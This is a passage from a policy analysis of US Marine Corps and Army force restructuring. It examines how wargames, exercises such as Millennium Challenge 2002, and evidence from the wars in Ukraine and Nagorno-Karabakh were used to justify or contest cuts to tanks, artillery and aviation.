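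The Pentagon does not appear to have published it. A member of the critics' team wrote on Marine Corps Compass Points, a newsletter opposed to Force Design, that the Pentagon had given the job to CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy and Marines. He said that CNA's unclassified report was "pretty damning" and had "yet to see the light of day". No official source has confirmed either claim, and the writer has an obvious interest in them. He also complained that CNA was not independent, and he had grounds, since CNA's *Marine Corps Program* describes analysts who work inside Marine commands. A harsh report from such an organisation would count heavily against the plan, but the claim proves nothing about Force Design until someone publishes the report.

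The Congressional Research Service found no similar provisions in the next two defence acts. Congress asked for an independent review four years after the Corps began its cuts, but then did not use the law to insist on seeing it. That was weak oversight, whatever the review concluded. Publishing the review would also help the Corps if the findings were favourable.

### What the Corps kept and changed

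General Eric Smith, who had worked on every part of the plan as Berger's deputy, succeeded him in 2023. He said he would restore anything that research, wargames or experiments showed the Corps needed, but he refused to "co-commandant with anyone". In August 2024 he wrote that no programme was untouchable and that the Corps had already adjusted the amount of cannon artillery, the aircraft units and the equipment for crossing rivers and gaps.

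The U.S. Marine Corps' *Force Design Update* (2025), which Smith released that October, made the largest change by cutting the planned number of littoral regiments from three to two. The 3rd, in Hawaii, reached its first level of readiness in December 2023, and the Corps expected the 12th, in Japan, to do so in 2026. The 4th Marine Regiment, which was to become the third littoral regiment, will stay an infantry regiment with reinforcements. Smith attributed the decision to what the Corps had learned from testing. The equipment and people planned for the conversion will go instead to the larger Marine force in the Pacific that includes all three regiments, and its commander can assign them as needed. Smith also settled on a rifle squad of 13 Marines after trials of several sizes, and added a Marine to operate small attack drones.

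The critics could call the change a partial win, since the Corps ended up with the couple of units Zinni had wanted for the island mission. But he had also wanted the rest of the force left alone, and the tanks and most of the cannon are still gone. The Corps's description of itself has also moved closer to the critics' view. Berger wrote in 2019 that he was not building a force for every kind of operation, but in May 2026 Smith, the current commandant, opened his testimony to the House Armed Services Committee by calling the Corps "globally responsive" and a combined-arms force (Smith, 2026). The new description may reflect a real change of emphasis, or only a better choice of words for an audience that had heard the generals' complaints.

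The new equipment is late. The Corps sent the first six anti-ship launchers to the 3rd regiment in 2023 and took them to an exercise in the Philippines in 2025, but its batteries will not all have their full 18 launchers until fiscal 2033. The Navy asked for $1.96 billion in its 2026 budget for the first nine landing ships, and until they arrive the Marines will use borrowed and commercial vessels. Van Riper warned in 2022 of a gap of up to eight years. On the Corps's schedule, the missile batteries will take eleven years to reach full strength, although some of them can already fight.

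### Which steps the Corps could undo

The Corps could reverse some of its decisions within months, and it has. Changing the size of a squad or a battalion mainly involves people and training. The third littoral regiment was easy to cancel because the 4th Marines had not yet converted. The Corps could also keep the Osprey squadrons easily, since it still had the aircraft and crews. It could put more F-35s in each squadron because it still plans to buy 420 of them, though a shortage of pilots would slow this down.

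Rebuilding the cannon force would take longer. The seven remaining batteries preserve the specialty and could train new gunners, so the Corps might restore several more in a few years if it found the guns and about a hundred Marines for each. Restoring three infantry battalions would require about 2,400 Marines, plus supporting units, while the budget assumes a smaller Corps. The law enforcement and bridging units are small, but the 2020 plan also abolished their specialties, so restoring them would require new instructors.

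The tanks would be the hardest to restore. The Corps has given almost all of them to the Army, its tank crews have left or retrained, and it has no bridges or recovery vehicles to support tanks. Work suggested that it could buy the Army's new light tank if experiments showed a need, but the Army cancelled that vehicle in 2025. Unlike the Dutch, the Corps could draw on a large tank force in its own country, with schools and spare vehicles. It could probably form a battalion from Army tanks and former soldiers in several years. The Corps would then face the same weight problem on the landing craft.

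The decision was more defensible than the critics allowed, because the Army still had tanks. But Berger took the least reversible step first, giving up all the Corps's tanks before running the large experiments he had promised. Before 2020 the Corps had two active tank battalions and one in the reserve. It could have closed the active ones and kept the reserve battalion for a few years, which would have preserved crews and instructors while the trials ran. This would have cost money that Berger wanted for missiles, and he might have judged the cost too high. The public record contains no estimate of it.

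## Wargames, exercises and field experiments as evidence

Berger and his critics disagreed about whether experiments should come before cuts, but both assumed that experiments could show who was right. Some can, depending largely on the kind of test and who controls it.

### Four kinds of test

In a wargame, umpires work out the results of the players' decisions using rules, dice or a computer. Games are good at revealing moves that the planners never considered, because the opponent is a person trying to win. Most games run only once or twice, so they are poor evidence of how likely a result is. The sponsor chooses the scenario, each side's weapons and when play stops, and any of these choices can decide who wins.

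A computer model replaces the players with equations. Analysts can run it thousands of times to find out which assumptions matter most. If an enemy fires 20 missiles at a ship and analysts assume that its defences stop 95 percent of them, one gets through and the ship may survive. If they assume 80 percent, four get through and the ship probably sinks. Nobody has measured that percentage in a war against a strong navy, so an analyst could choose either figure in good faith, and a sponsor who wants the ship to survive can ask for the higher one.

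A live exercise puts real troops and equipment in the field without real fire. It tests things that games and models tend to assume, such as how long a unit takes to load its vehicles or whether two headquarters can exchange messages. It gives weaker evidence about casualties, because umpires or sensors have to decide who would have died. Safety rules, shipping lanes and aircraft schedules also limit what troops can do. Because the troops are there to train, organisers are reluctant to let the battle end early.

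In a field experiment, a service organises or equips several units differently, gives them the same tasks and compares the results. A good experiment includes a unit of the existing type for comparison. Field experiments are the best way to learn whether one size of battalion works better than another, but a sponsor can choose tasks that suit the favoured unit, give it the best crews, or decide which measurements count after seeing the results. They also need equipment that already exists, and the most important parts of a new concept often don't exist yet.

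### The US Navy's games and fleet exercises

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College played hundreds of wargames, many of them against Japan. Student officers moved model ships across a floor marked out as an ocean, and umpires calculated the damage from tables. The Navy also took much of its fleet to sea almost every year from 1923 to 1940 for exercises called fleet problems. In most of the 21 fleet problems, two sides tried to beat each other.

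Naval officers took ideas about aircraft carriers from the war games at the Naval War College in Newport to the fleet and back. Captain Joseph Reeves worked on the games in the mid-1920s. The games suggested that the effect of an air attack depended heavily on how many aircraft arrived at once, so a carrier that could launch only a few at a time was worth little. Reeves took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and drilled the crew of the experimental carrier Langley in faster launches and landings. Within a few years, the ship went from operating about 14 aircraft to about 40.

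In the fleet problem of January 1929, the new carrier Saratoga left the battleships behind, approached the Panama Canal at night with a single escort and launched about 70 aircraft before dawn. Umpires ruled that the attack had succeeded, but also that the defenders later sank the Saratoga. The exercise therefore gave valid evidence to officers who believed in carriers and to those who doubted them.

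The games also changed the plan for a war with Japan. In the 1920s many officers wanted to send the fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. In the games, a fleet that did this tended to arrive damaged, with no base nearby for repairs. By the mid-1930s the Navy's planners had turned to a slower advance, capturing islands for bases on the way.

Several things made these trials persuasive. The Navy repeated them for two decades, so the argument didn't depend on any one result. The officers who played at Newport later commanded ships in the fleet problems, where they could see whether what they had learned in the games was right. After each fleet problem, commanders criticised how both sides had performed in front of a large group of officers. And since the Navy was adding carriers without scrapping battleships, an admiral could admit that carriers had done well without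 giving up his own ships.

The trials did not change every admiral's mind about battleships, and officers also learned some wrong lessons from repeated exercises. Umpires were quick to rule that aircraft or sonar had found and sunk a submarine, so captains learned to be very cautious. In 1942 the Navy had to replace many of them for failing to attack. More exercises under the same rules would not have corrected this.

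### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US military ran Millennium Challenge 2002 on the orders of Congress. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the country had ever conducted. More than 13,500 service members took part from 24 July to 15 August 2002, some in live exercises and some through a network of 42 linked computer models. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) puts the cost at $250 million.

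Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the services to fight together, wanted to run an experiment to assess a concept called "rapid decisive operations". The idea was that American forces with much better information could finish in weeks a war that would otherwise take months. The concept relied on a new intelligence process, operational net assessment, which would analyse the enemy's politics, economy and armed forces as one system and predict how the enemy would react. General William Kernan, who headed the command, called the experiment the key to transforming the military.

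The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell commanded the American side with a staff of 350. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded an opposing force of 90 and played a rogue general who controlled part of a country much like Iran or Iraq. Van Riper already distrusted these events. In a game the year before, the controllers told him that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the American commander never knew where they were. This time, according to Zenko, the command promised him an honest game, and Kernan said just before the experiment that the opposing force "has the ability to win here."

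The Americans sent Van Riper an ultimatum that included surrender. Since his character could not accept it, he decided to strike first. He knew the Americans would listen to his radios and telephones, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights from the control towers. He rehearsed the attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and the Americans did not react. When their fleet was in the Gulf, he fired missiles from the shore, ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats packed with explosives rushed the American ships. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences. Van Riper said it was over in five or ten minutes.

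Accounts of the damage differ. Zenko reports 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, while OODA Loop, drawing on the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon*, describes a fleet of 16. Van Riper's own account is *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), a secret report that the Pentagon declassified in 2024. According to the report, a retired naval officer with thirty years of surface warfare experience assessed the hits and found heavy losses. The experiment's controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [the American force] to continue the exercise".

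Paratroopers and Marines were waiting to carry out a real landing, and Kernan had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours, so he told the controllers to refloat the fleet. Bell's side learned from the first attack and fought off later ones.

### The constraints and the complaint

From then on the controllers increasingly restricted the opposing force. They barred it from firing on the aircraft that carried the landing troops, and told it to leave its air defences in the open where the Americans could destroy them. Van Riper asked to use the chemical weapons his character possessed, and the exercise director refused. Both sides were supposed to limit fighting for twelve hours of each day, but the controllers changed the rules for these hours twice in two days. One version let only the Americans start combat at night.

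On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper stopped commanding and stayed on as an adviser. According to his report, the American side found on 5 August that it could not gather enough troops to take four disputed islands, so the controllers had the defenders of two surrender. The report also records that American sensors could not find the enemy commander, and that the controllers supplied his location every day until a raid killed him on schedule. According to Van Riper, Bell presented a planned raid at a review on 1 August as a sign that operational net assessment worked, but the information for the raid had come directly from the controllers, who later added it to the assessment's database.

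By Van Riper's count, the Americans also fired 117 ship-launched interceptors at ballistic missiles, 67 more than the Navy could have had by 2007 even if deliveries had come a year early.

His report is more careful than the story that later grew up around it. He rated the effect of each constraint on the assessment as minor, moderate or significant. For example, he rated the lack of independent reporters in the simulated news as minor and the loss of a free opponent after 29 July as very significant. He concluded that the event could count only as training that might have helped to refine some procedures. His complaint became public after an e-mail in which he set out his concerns reached the Army Times.

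### The organisers' reply

Kernan answered at a September press conference, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that much of Van Riper's criticism was valid from the point of view of the opposing force, but that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise. An exercise measures troops against existing doctrine, while an experiment tests a hypothesis, so its organisers have to make sure they reach the events they want to study. If an enemy had spread chemicals on a real landing zone, Kernan said, his forces would have waited or gone somewhere else. In the experiment they could do neither, because the aircraft were borrowed and the end date was fixed.

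He also cast doubt on the sinking of the fleet. Real ships taking part in the landing had to use approved training lanes close to shore. The computer moved the simulated fleet to match them, so ships that would normally have fought from over the horizon were suddenly within sight of the enemy. The organisers had also switched off part of the model of the ships' defences after it started shooting at civilian traffic.

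This is a good reason not to treat the losses as a forecast, but a poor defence of what the command did in the weeks after the restart. Kernan himself said that simulations were easy to stop, reset and run again, and a second run with the fleet in its proper place could have shown how much of the losses were due to the error. The command could also have separated the landing from the simulated war, so that the troops could train on their fixed schedule whatever the two commanders did in the simulation. Because it tied the two together, losing a simulated fleet threatened a real training event.

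Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiment under Kernan, said the controllers could see an attack coming and watched the American staff miss it. This finding did not depend on the faulty ship model. Operational net assessment was supposed to give warning, and Cash said of it, "Well, obviously, it failed." Bell had sensed trouble from talking to other commanders, but his staff's tools indicated otherwise. Kernan said the command would put forward only two of its four main concepts. It was holding back operational net assessment and the wider theory built on it, though he expected both to succeed eventually. Zenko writes that officials told the press they had validated every major concept, but Kernan claimed less than that in his statement that day.

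Kernan insisted that the command had not decided anything in advance, but its own final report, made public only years later, said the controllers had constrained the opposing force until "the end state was scripted". Van Riper was right on the main point. The $250 million exercise still produced some useful knowledge, though it did not show that a war would be rapid or decisive. The live part showed, for instance, that a commander could plan a landing from a transport aircraft while talking to more than 400 planners, using equipment that cost about $500,000. In his later commands, Bell set up at least 20 teams to argue the enemy's side.

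### Future Combat Systems

In October 1999, the Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, promised that the Army would be able to send a combat brigade anywhere in the world in 96 hours. The 70-ton Abrams tank made that impossible. The Army planned to replace it with vehicles under 20 tons that would fit in a C-130 transport aircraft. According to Government Executive's *Future tanks could surprise critics* (2006), a network of sensors and robots would protect the new vehicles in place of heavy armour, and their crews would find the enemy first and destroy it from a distance. The programme, Future Combat Systems, became the most ambitious purchase the Army had ever planned.

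The Army had rehearsed the idea in annual wargames since 1997. *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (Pernin et al., RAND, 2012) describes how much those games assumed. All but one of the early games were about large conventional wars against another state. The players' forces had excellent information about the enemy and moved in aircraft that could land vertically carrying an armoured vehicle. No such aircraft existed. The Marines' Osprey could lift five tons, and the design eventually needed an aircraft that could lift roughly 30.

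A wargame that assumes an army has good information can show how the army would use it, but not whether the army would get it. The Army's training command understood this at first, and a 1998 memorandum from one of its generals described the games as a way to identify problems for later study. But the games gave senior officers a vivid picture of a light force winning, which they came to treat as proof. Pernin and colleagues conclude that the games entrenched the concept and that the Army never seriously considered an alternative.

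Engineers could have tested the trade of armour for information early on by asking how often a sensor network would miss a hidden enemy and how many hits a 20-ton vehicle could survive after such a miss. Instead, the Army began full development in 2003 before it had done the technical analysis behind most of its requirements. The two most important capabilities, transport by C-130 and instant intelligence for small units, had the weakest technical support. The network also depended on new radios from a separate, troubled programme.

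The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then tested the concept. Insurgents planted roadside bombs, and no intelligence the Army could obtain made up for a lack of physical protection. The Army scaled back what it expected from the network and ordered hulls shaped to deflect blasts. The vehicles grew heavier, although the Army never formally dropped the C-130 requirement. By 2009 most of the critical technologies had worked as prototypes, but the concept that combined them had failed. Secretary Gates cancelled the programme that year, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion on it.

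Overall, RAND judged the Army's intent largely correct and blamed the execution. The Army had paid for the review, and two of the review's authors had earlier written reports on the problems that the wargames raised, so they may have been inclined to fault the use of the games more than the games themselves. But their evidence supports a harsher conclusion about the concept, because its central assumption failed in the first wars the Army fought after adopting it.

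The Army lost money and years of modernisation, but it had kept the Abrams tank in service while it developed the replacement, and Abrams crews fought in Iraq throughout. If it had disposed of its tanks in 1999 to pay for the new vehicles, as the Marines did with theirs in 2020, it would have gone to war with neither the Abrams nor its replacement.

### The tests behind Force Design

When Van Riper criticized Force Design twenty years later, he made much the same request as in 2002. He wanted the changes to rest on thorough study, not on projections of what the Corps might need.

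The best public account of the Corps's wargames comes from Tim Barrick, a retired colonel who ran them from 2018 to 2021. In *On Future Wars and the Marine Corps*, published in War on the Rocks, he says a small group of colonels and generals spent two months of 2019 designing the new force. Berger then reviewed the design with his senior generals for two more months and approved it in September. Barrick's team played a series of games to identify the risks of the proposed cuts only after that approval.

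The games had some effect, because Berger went ahead with some cuts and put off others until he had more analysis. Afterwards the Corps convened more than two dozen planning teams, usually of 20 to 30 experts each, to work out details and propose adjustments. Many earlier wargames and studies had also fed into the plan. But Barrick accepts one serious criticism, that Berger gave his planners "a single course of action", which dominated the games and analysis and left them little room to consider alternatives. Barrick also says Berger cut the tanks after only limited analysis because he was confident and willing to accept the risk.

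Barrick thinks Berger was heading in the right direction, so these admissions count for more than the same charges would from a critic. A game that plays only one design can find ways to improve it but cannot show that it is better than another, such as a force with two littoral regiments and a reserve tank battalion. Barrick adds that the early games gave little priority to land campaigns because Berger had told the Corps not to hedge against them. Critics expected the new force to fail in those campaigns. Barrick also reports that, in his experience, small island forces would handle most crises better than the old force, but readers have to take his word for it.

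The infantry trials are much stronger evidence, because the Corps ran them with real battalions. It concluded that the planned battalion of 735 Marines was "not operationally suitable", according to the Corps's 2023 update, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. The larger battalion of 811 gained all-weather surveillance, more anti-armour and indirect-fire weapons, and its own support troops.

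The Marine Corps also tested rifle squads of different sizes. The largest had 15 Marines, including an assistant leader and a Marine to manage the growing number of sensors and weapons, but the Corps then went back to 13 (South, 2025, *Back to 13-Marine squads and a new company for infantry battalions*).

In both trials the Corps tested a proposed battalion size with real units and changed it in response to the results. The sponsors of Millennium Challenge did not put their main concept through a test it could fail. The Corps's trials helped to show how many Marines a battalion needs for its tasks. They could not show whether a battalion on a small island would survive Chinese missiles or receive enough food and ammunition, because nobody can reproduce the missiles and the landing ships did not exist.

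### What a sceptic could check

Most people can't see the results of the classified games, and fairly so, since a detailed account of how the Marines lose would be useful to China. But sceptics could judge whether the games were able to expose a bad plan without seeing the results. They would need to know how many designs the Corps played, who commanded the enemy side, whether the old force was run through the same scenarios, and what would have counted as failure. The Corps could release all of this without giving away a war plan. Barrick has already given a partial account of how many designs were played, and it does not favour the Corps.

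A sceptic could also compare the equipment in the games with what the Corps will actually have. The Corps says it needs nine medium landing ships to move one regiment, and the Navy has only begun buying them. If each regiment had its ships in the games, the games tested a force that will not exist for years, much as the American side in 2002 fired interceptors that the Navy did not yet own. Members of Congress and their cleared staff could check this quickly by asking for the list of units and equipment in each game.

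Outsiders can also run wargames. In January 2023 CSIS published the rules and results of an unclassified game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which it had played 24 times with varying assumptions. It found some value in the littoral regiments but recommended capping their number, because political and operational difficulties limited their use. The Corps later moved in that direction, though it credited its own testing. Mark Cancian, one of the game's designers, had already criticised Force Design, so supporters of the plan might distrust the rules. Because the rules are public, however, supporters can change any that look wrong and play the game again.

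### Designing a test that both sides would accept

The disputes of 2002 and 2020 suggest conditions the two sides could agree on before a test begins. The opponent has to be free to win and to keep winning, because an opponent whose victory the organisers can cancel is little better than a scripted one. Some limits, such as safety rules for live troops, are unavoidable, and Van Riper's practice of grading each limit by its effect would let readers see how much of the result to trust. It helps if the person who can stop or restart play doesn't answer to the concept's sponsor. In Millennium Challenge, Kernan was the sponsor and also ordered the fleet refloated.

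Both sides need to agree beforehand on a specific result that would count as failure. For the island concept, they might have agreed that it failed if, in most of the games, the Marines lost half their launchers before firing. That figure is invented, and the real one would take hard bargaining. Without such a figure, sponsors can explain away a bad result, as the British tank enthusiasts did in the 1920s, and critics can explain away a good one.

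One game is seldom enough to test a concept. If a concept would fail in one war out of four, a single game would not reveal the weakness three times in four. Five games would reveal it at least once about 76 percent of the time, and ten games about 94 percent, provided that the games are independent and the rules are sound. If the rules contain a mistake, as the Navy's did about submarines, every game will repeat it. This is one of the best reasons to involve critics. They are the most likely to notice a rule that favours the concept, and they will find it harder to reject a result if they helped to write the rules.

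Critics have motives too. Zenko points out that Van Riper set out to win in order to show that the concepts were unsound. That motive suits an opposing commander but would be a problem in an umpire. Kernan said he had chosen Van Riper because he was controversial, which was a sound decision. For Force Design, the Corps could have asked Van Riper or one of his allies to command either the Chinese side or the old force with its tanks against the same enemy, with umpires whom both camps had approved. Secrecy did not rule this out, because retired generals can hold clearances.

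Publication matters most when the sponsor dislikes the result. Van Riper classified his own report as secret, and Kernan told reporters in 2002 that much of it would probably be releasable. The release took 22 years, so nobody could use the report to question the concepts before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Sponsors and critics could avoid this by agreeing before the test on a release date and on publishing a short unclassified summary that both would sign.

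Even a test that met all these conditions would settle only the question it was designed to answer. A fair series of games about the islands might have persuaded the retired generals that small missile units could survive there. But many of them were more worried about a war in a city or a desert, so the Corps would have had to test the same force in those settings too.

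## Evidence from current wars and the US Army's transformation plan

In a real war the enemy is free to win, and nobody can overrule the results, as officials can in a wargame by ordering a sunken fleet refloated. A service chief who wants to give up tanks can show a senator film of tanks burning in Ukraine, and most senators will find that more persuasive than a classified wargame. According to the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), its newest guidance on fighting a war, current wars inform every assumption behind the Army's operating concept. Since the spring of 2025, Army leaders have also cited Ukraine as a reason to move money from helicopters and vehicles into drones.

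### Why other countries' wars mislead

The Turkish TB2 drone shows how quickly this kind of evidence can go out of date. In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for six weeks over Nagorno-Karabakh, and used TB2s and Israeli exploding drones to destroy Armenian tanks, guns and air defences. Most of those defences were old Soviet systems that struggled to find small, slow aircraft. In early 2022 Ukraine's TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in much the same way. Then Russia organised its air defences properly, and the TB2 largely disappeared from the front. A large fleet bought on the evidence of Nagorno-Karabakh would have been effective in Ukraine for only about two months.

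The cheap drones that replaced it have gone through several rounds of the same contest. Each side learned to jam the other's radio links, and both then began flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. *On the Posture of the United States Army* (Driscoll and LaNeve, 2026), joint testimony by the Army's civilian secretary and its acting chief of staff, describes a battlefield "changing in a matter of days, not years". If that is right, many lessons from Ukraine will be out of date before Congress can pass a budget based on them.

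Neither army controls the air over the front, so both use drones and artillery for work that American commanders would normally give to aircraft. Ukraine relied on drones even more heavily when it ran short of shells. An American army might lose its air support in a war with China, but it would fight over different ground and with different supplies.

Some lessons are easy to adopt and easy to drop. General James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense (2022) that he had held back the Army's main operations manual to include lessons from Ukraine, and that the Army would update it as it learned more. The manual, the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022), cites both Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. When it came out in October 2022, the war in Ukraine was less than eight months old, and small exploding drones were not yet the main weapon there. The Army can rewrite a manual in a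 year, but it would need far longer to rebuild a force it had disbanded because of what it learned in those months.

### How both sides of the Marine dispute used the wars

Berger announced the Marine cuts six months before the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh and almost two years before Russia invaded Ukraine. Neither war can have influenced his decision, but he and his critics both cited them afterwards as support for their positions. CSIS collected their arguments in 2022.

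Berger defended giving up tanks by pointing to both wars, where missiles that dive onto a tank's thin top armour had made heavy vehicles vulnerable. Noel Williams, a lieutenant colonel who supported the plan, argued that small, scattered Ukrainian infantry units with guided weapons had held off armoured forces without control of the air. Those units looked much like the ones Berger wanted on the Pacific islands.

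Anthony Zinni, one of the retired generals who opposed the plan, thought Russia was discovering the limits of high technology, because only troops on the ground can control people and territory. He wanted a force with the full set of combined arms. The lesson for Bing West, the former Pentagon official, was that aggressors choose the time and place of a war, so Marines had to be ready to fight anywhere. He thought money spent on the South China Sea would not help them elsewhere.

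West's argument has held up best because it does not depend on how any weapon performed. Russia attacked somewhere the Marine plan was not designed for, and no later countermeasure can change that. Film of burning tanks makes Berger's argument look stronger than it is. The wars showed that tanks are vulnerable, but he needed to show that Marines would do better without them. Infantry in trucks are more vulnerable to the same missiles. Williams's comparison also leaves out supply. The Ukrainians were fighting at home and could bring up ammunition by road, but the Marines would need landing ships that the Navy has only begun to buy.

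The use of artillery in Ukraine also gave the critics some support. Both armies fired thousands of shells a day, and Ukraine urgently asked for towed 155 mm howitzers, the type the Marines were cutting. Some of the howitzers that the United States sent in April 2022 came from the Marines.

The CSIS analysis warned against drawing any broad conclusions because the Russian army had fought so badly. Tank columns without infantry protection have always been easy targets, so their destruction may reflect poor command more than any weakness in tanks.

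The US Army looked at the same wars and decided to build a new tank. *How Ukraine's Drone War Is Forcing the U.S. Army to Rewrite* (2025) describes the plan for a lighter Abrams with a remote-controlled turret and better protection against drones. Pulling a disabled Abrams off the battlefield now takes two recovery vehicles, and drones would target all three.

### What destroys equipment in Ukraine

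Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research organisation, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Supporters of divestment often cite figures like this. But Watling and Reynolds also reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which an operator steers by video, failed to reach their targets. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it.

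Both findings can be true because the drones are so cheap. Suppose that 30 percent of them reach their targets and that 40 percent of those destroy the tank they hit. The second figure is invented, but it fits the finding. Ukraine would then need about eight drones to destroy a tank. At $500 each, they would cost around $4,000, far less than the tank is worth. But the tank's crew could still expect to survive several attacks, any one of which might kill the passengers in a truck.

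The share of losses a weapon causes depends partly on how often armies use it, so drones would account for a smaller share if Ukraine had never run short of shells. Counts of wrecked vehicles also leave out part of what artillery does, since a barrage that destroys nothing can still stop an attack by keeping soldiers in their trenches. The 60 to 70 percent figure is good evidence that an army needs drones and defences against them. But Russia and Ukraine have kept using guns and tanks, so the figure is poor evidence that an army can do without either.

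Task & Purpose's *Brutality over precision* reports on a 170-page US Army study of Russian tactics, which found that the Russians have done better by relying on brutality and on quantity over quality. An army that expects a war like that has to be able to replace its losses. A small force with a few costly missiles would struggle to do that, and so would an army with a few hundred very expensive tanks.

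### What the Army cut and what it bought

On 30 April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to stop buying equipment he considered obsolete, disband some armour and aviation units, merge headquarters and "overcome parochial interests". The next day Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and General Randy George, then chief of staff, announced the Army Transformation Initiative. The Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026) sets out the order and the units affected, and Defense News (2025) itemises the first budget.

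| | Cut or reduced | Bought or sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Humvee, its newer replacement (the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle), M10 Booker light tank | Infantry Squad Vehicle, M1E3 Abrams tank ($723.5 million) |
| Helicopters | Older AH-64D Apaches, a new engine, one air cavalry squadron in each active aviation brigade | Tiltrotor aircraft to replace some Black Hawks ($1.2 billion more) |
| Drones | Gray Eagle, a planned tactical drone | Commercial drones for ten brigades |
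| Guns and missiles | Paladin howitzers, older anti-tank missiles | Rocket launchers, exploding drones for five brigades |
| Air defence | | Mobile short-range defences ($729 million), a new radar ($1.3 billion) |

The Army counted $4.9 billion of cuts in its fiscal 2026 request, about 2.5 percent of the $197.4 billion it sought. It planned to spend $8.9 billion on the transformation plan that year, according to Defense Daily's *Army's 'Invest To Divest' Strategy For Transformation Plan Includes $4.9 Billion*. The cuts could cover only a little over half of that spending, and a budget increase of nearly 7 percent made it easier to fund the rest. Driscoll reportedly said that the plan could save $48 billion over five years, or about $9.6 billion a year, nearly twice the first year's cuts. The Congressional Research Service found no consolidated account of the savings in the Army's budget.

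Some of the equipment was new. The Army held a dedication ceremony for the Booker in April 2024 and stopped paying for it a year later because of design flaws and doubts about transporting it to a war. The helicopter engine was still in development. The Army may have been right to drop both, but its leaders described all the cuts as getting rid of what was outdated, even though they included disappointing new projects as well as proven capabilities.

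The Army is changing its units much more than the budget figure suggests. It plans to turn all its infantry brigades, of about 4,500 soldiers each, into mobile brigades of about 1,900, and eight had converted by the end of October 2025. Between October and December, the Army also disbanded seven air cavalry squadrons, which fly attack helicopters and scout for their divisions. One observer cited by the Congressional Research Service calculated that each division loses half of its 48 newer Apaches as a result.

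The Army did test some of this first, by giving new drones and vehicles to working brigades and sending them through large exercises, an approach it called transforming in contact. George told Congress that one brigade had become 300 percent more effective at lethal targeting, according to an official news story, *Army leaders propose bolstering lethality through transformation* (Lacdan, 2025). The story leaves out what the Army measured and what it compared the brigade with. CSIS's *Fighting for Information* advised the Army to rethink how it fights before it restructures, and praised transforming in contact for following that order.

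Driscoll's main evidence at that hearing was a drone attack Ukraine had made days earlier on Russian bombers at their bases. He told lawmakers that Ukraine had inflicted billions of dollars of damage at a cost of tens of thousands. But the Ukrainians had smuggled the drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at parked aircraft, so the raid was a good reason to guard American airfields better and had little bearing on whether a division needs 24 Apaches or 48.

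### Congress asks to see the homework

Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told Driscoll and George in June 2025 that the plan sounded encouraging but "we need to see your homework". He wanted an assessment of the Army's needs, a detailed blueprint and a timeline. House appropriators complained that they could not properly consider the plan without knowing the costs, trade-offs and risks of each cut.

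Congress nevertheless let most of the cuts through. Defense Daily's *HASC Backs Army’s ATI Plans, While NDAA Draft Directs More Details* and *Senate Appropriators Back Army ATI Cuts But Knock ‘Disjointed Rollout’* report that both committees supported the divestments but were irritated by how the Army had explained them. The Senate appropriators objected to ending work on the helicopter engine.

Congress overruled the Army on some aircraft in the final bills. It funded 12 more Apaches and added $240 million for about eight Gray Eagles, which the Army had wanted to stop buying (Forecast International, *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill*, 2026). It also authorised multiyear purchases of Black Hawks (Breaking Defense, 2025). Appropriators rejected the Army's request for $1.7 billion that it could move freely among drones, counter-drone weapons and electronic warfare as the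 technology changed (Breaking Defense, 2026). Driscoll later conceded to reporters that the Army had partly lost Congress's trust through thirty years of late and over-budget projects (Fox News).

In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still could not tell whether the Army had a detailed plan, or whether the regional commanders who would have to fight with the new brigades had been able to raise concerns. Commanders had complained that they were not able to raise concerns about Force Design. The Army also had not said how it would judge success, and the researchers warned that without some measure, people might see the initiative as "transformation for the sake of transformation".

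### General George's removal and Hegseth's second look

On 2 April 2026, during the war with Iran, Hegseth asked George to retire at once. The Pentagon gave no reason (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Hegseth asks the Army’s top uniformed officer to step down*, 2026). Hegseth reportedly wanted a chief whose vision was closer to the administration's (The Washington Times, 2026). General David Hodne, who led the command responsible for transformation and training, lost his post the same day (Al-Monitor, 2026). George had done more than any other officer to promote the plan, but Hegseth had ordered it and announced it as his own, so a quarrel over the plan is only one possible explanation. When Representative Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, asked why George had gone, George's replacement, General Christopher LaNeve, referred him to Hegseth. Scott predicted a "chilling effect" on the services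 (Timotija, *Georgia Republican says ouster of Gen. George will have ‘chilling effect’*, 2026).

The Army's next budget request included only one new Black Hawk and five Chinooks. On 12 May Representative Rosa DeLauro, whose Connecticut district includes the Black Hawk factory, told Hegseth that the request would take more than $5 billion from the aviation industry and effectively shut down production of the Army's current aircraft. Hegseth replied that the department was taking another look. AviationPros' *Hegseth Rethinking Army Reforms, Cuts to Aviation* also quotes Driscoll, who expected foreign sales to keep the production lines running and thought the Humvee might still be useful on the border and in natural disasters.

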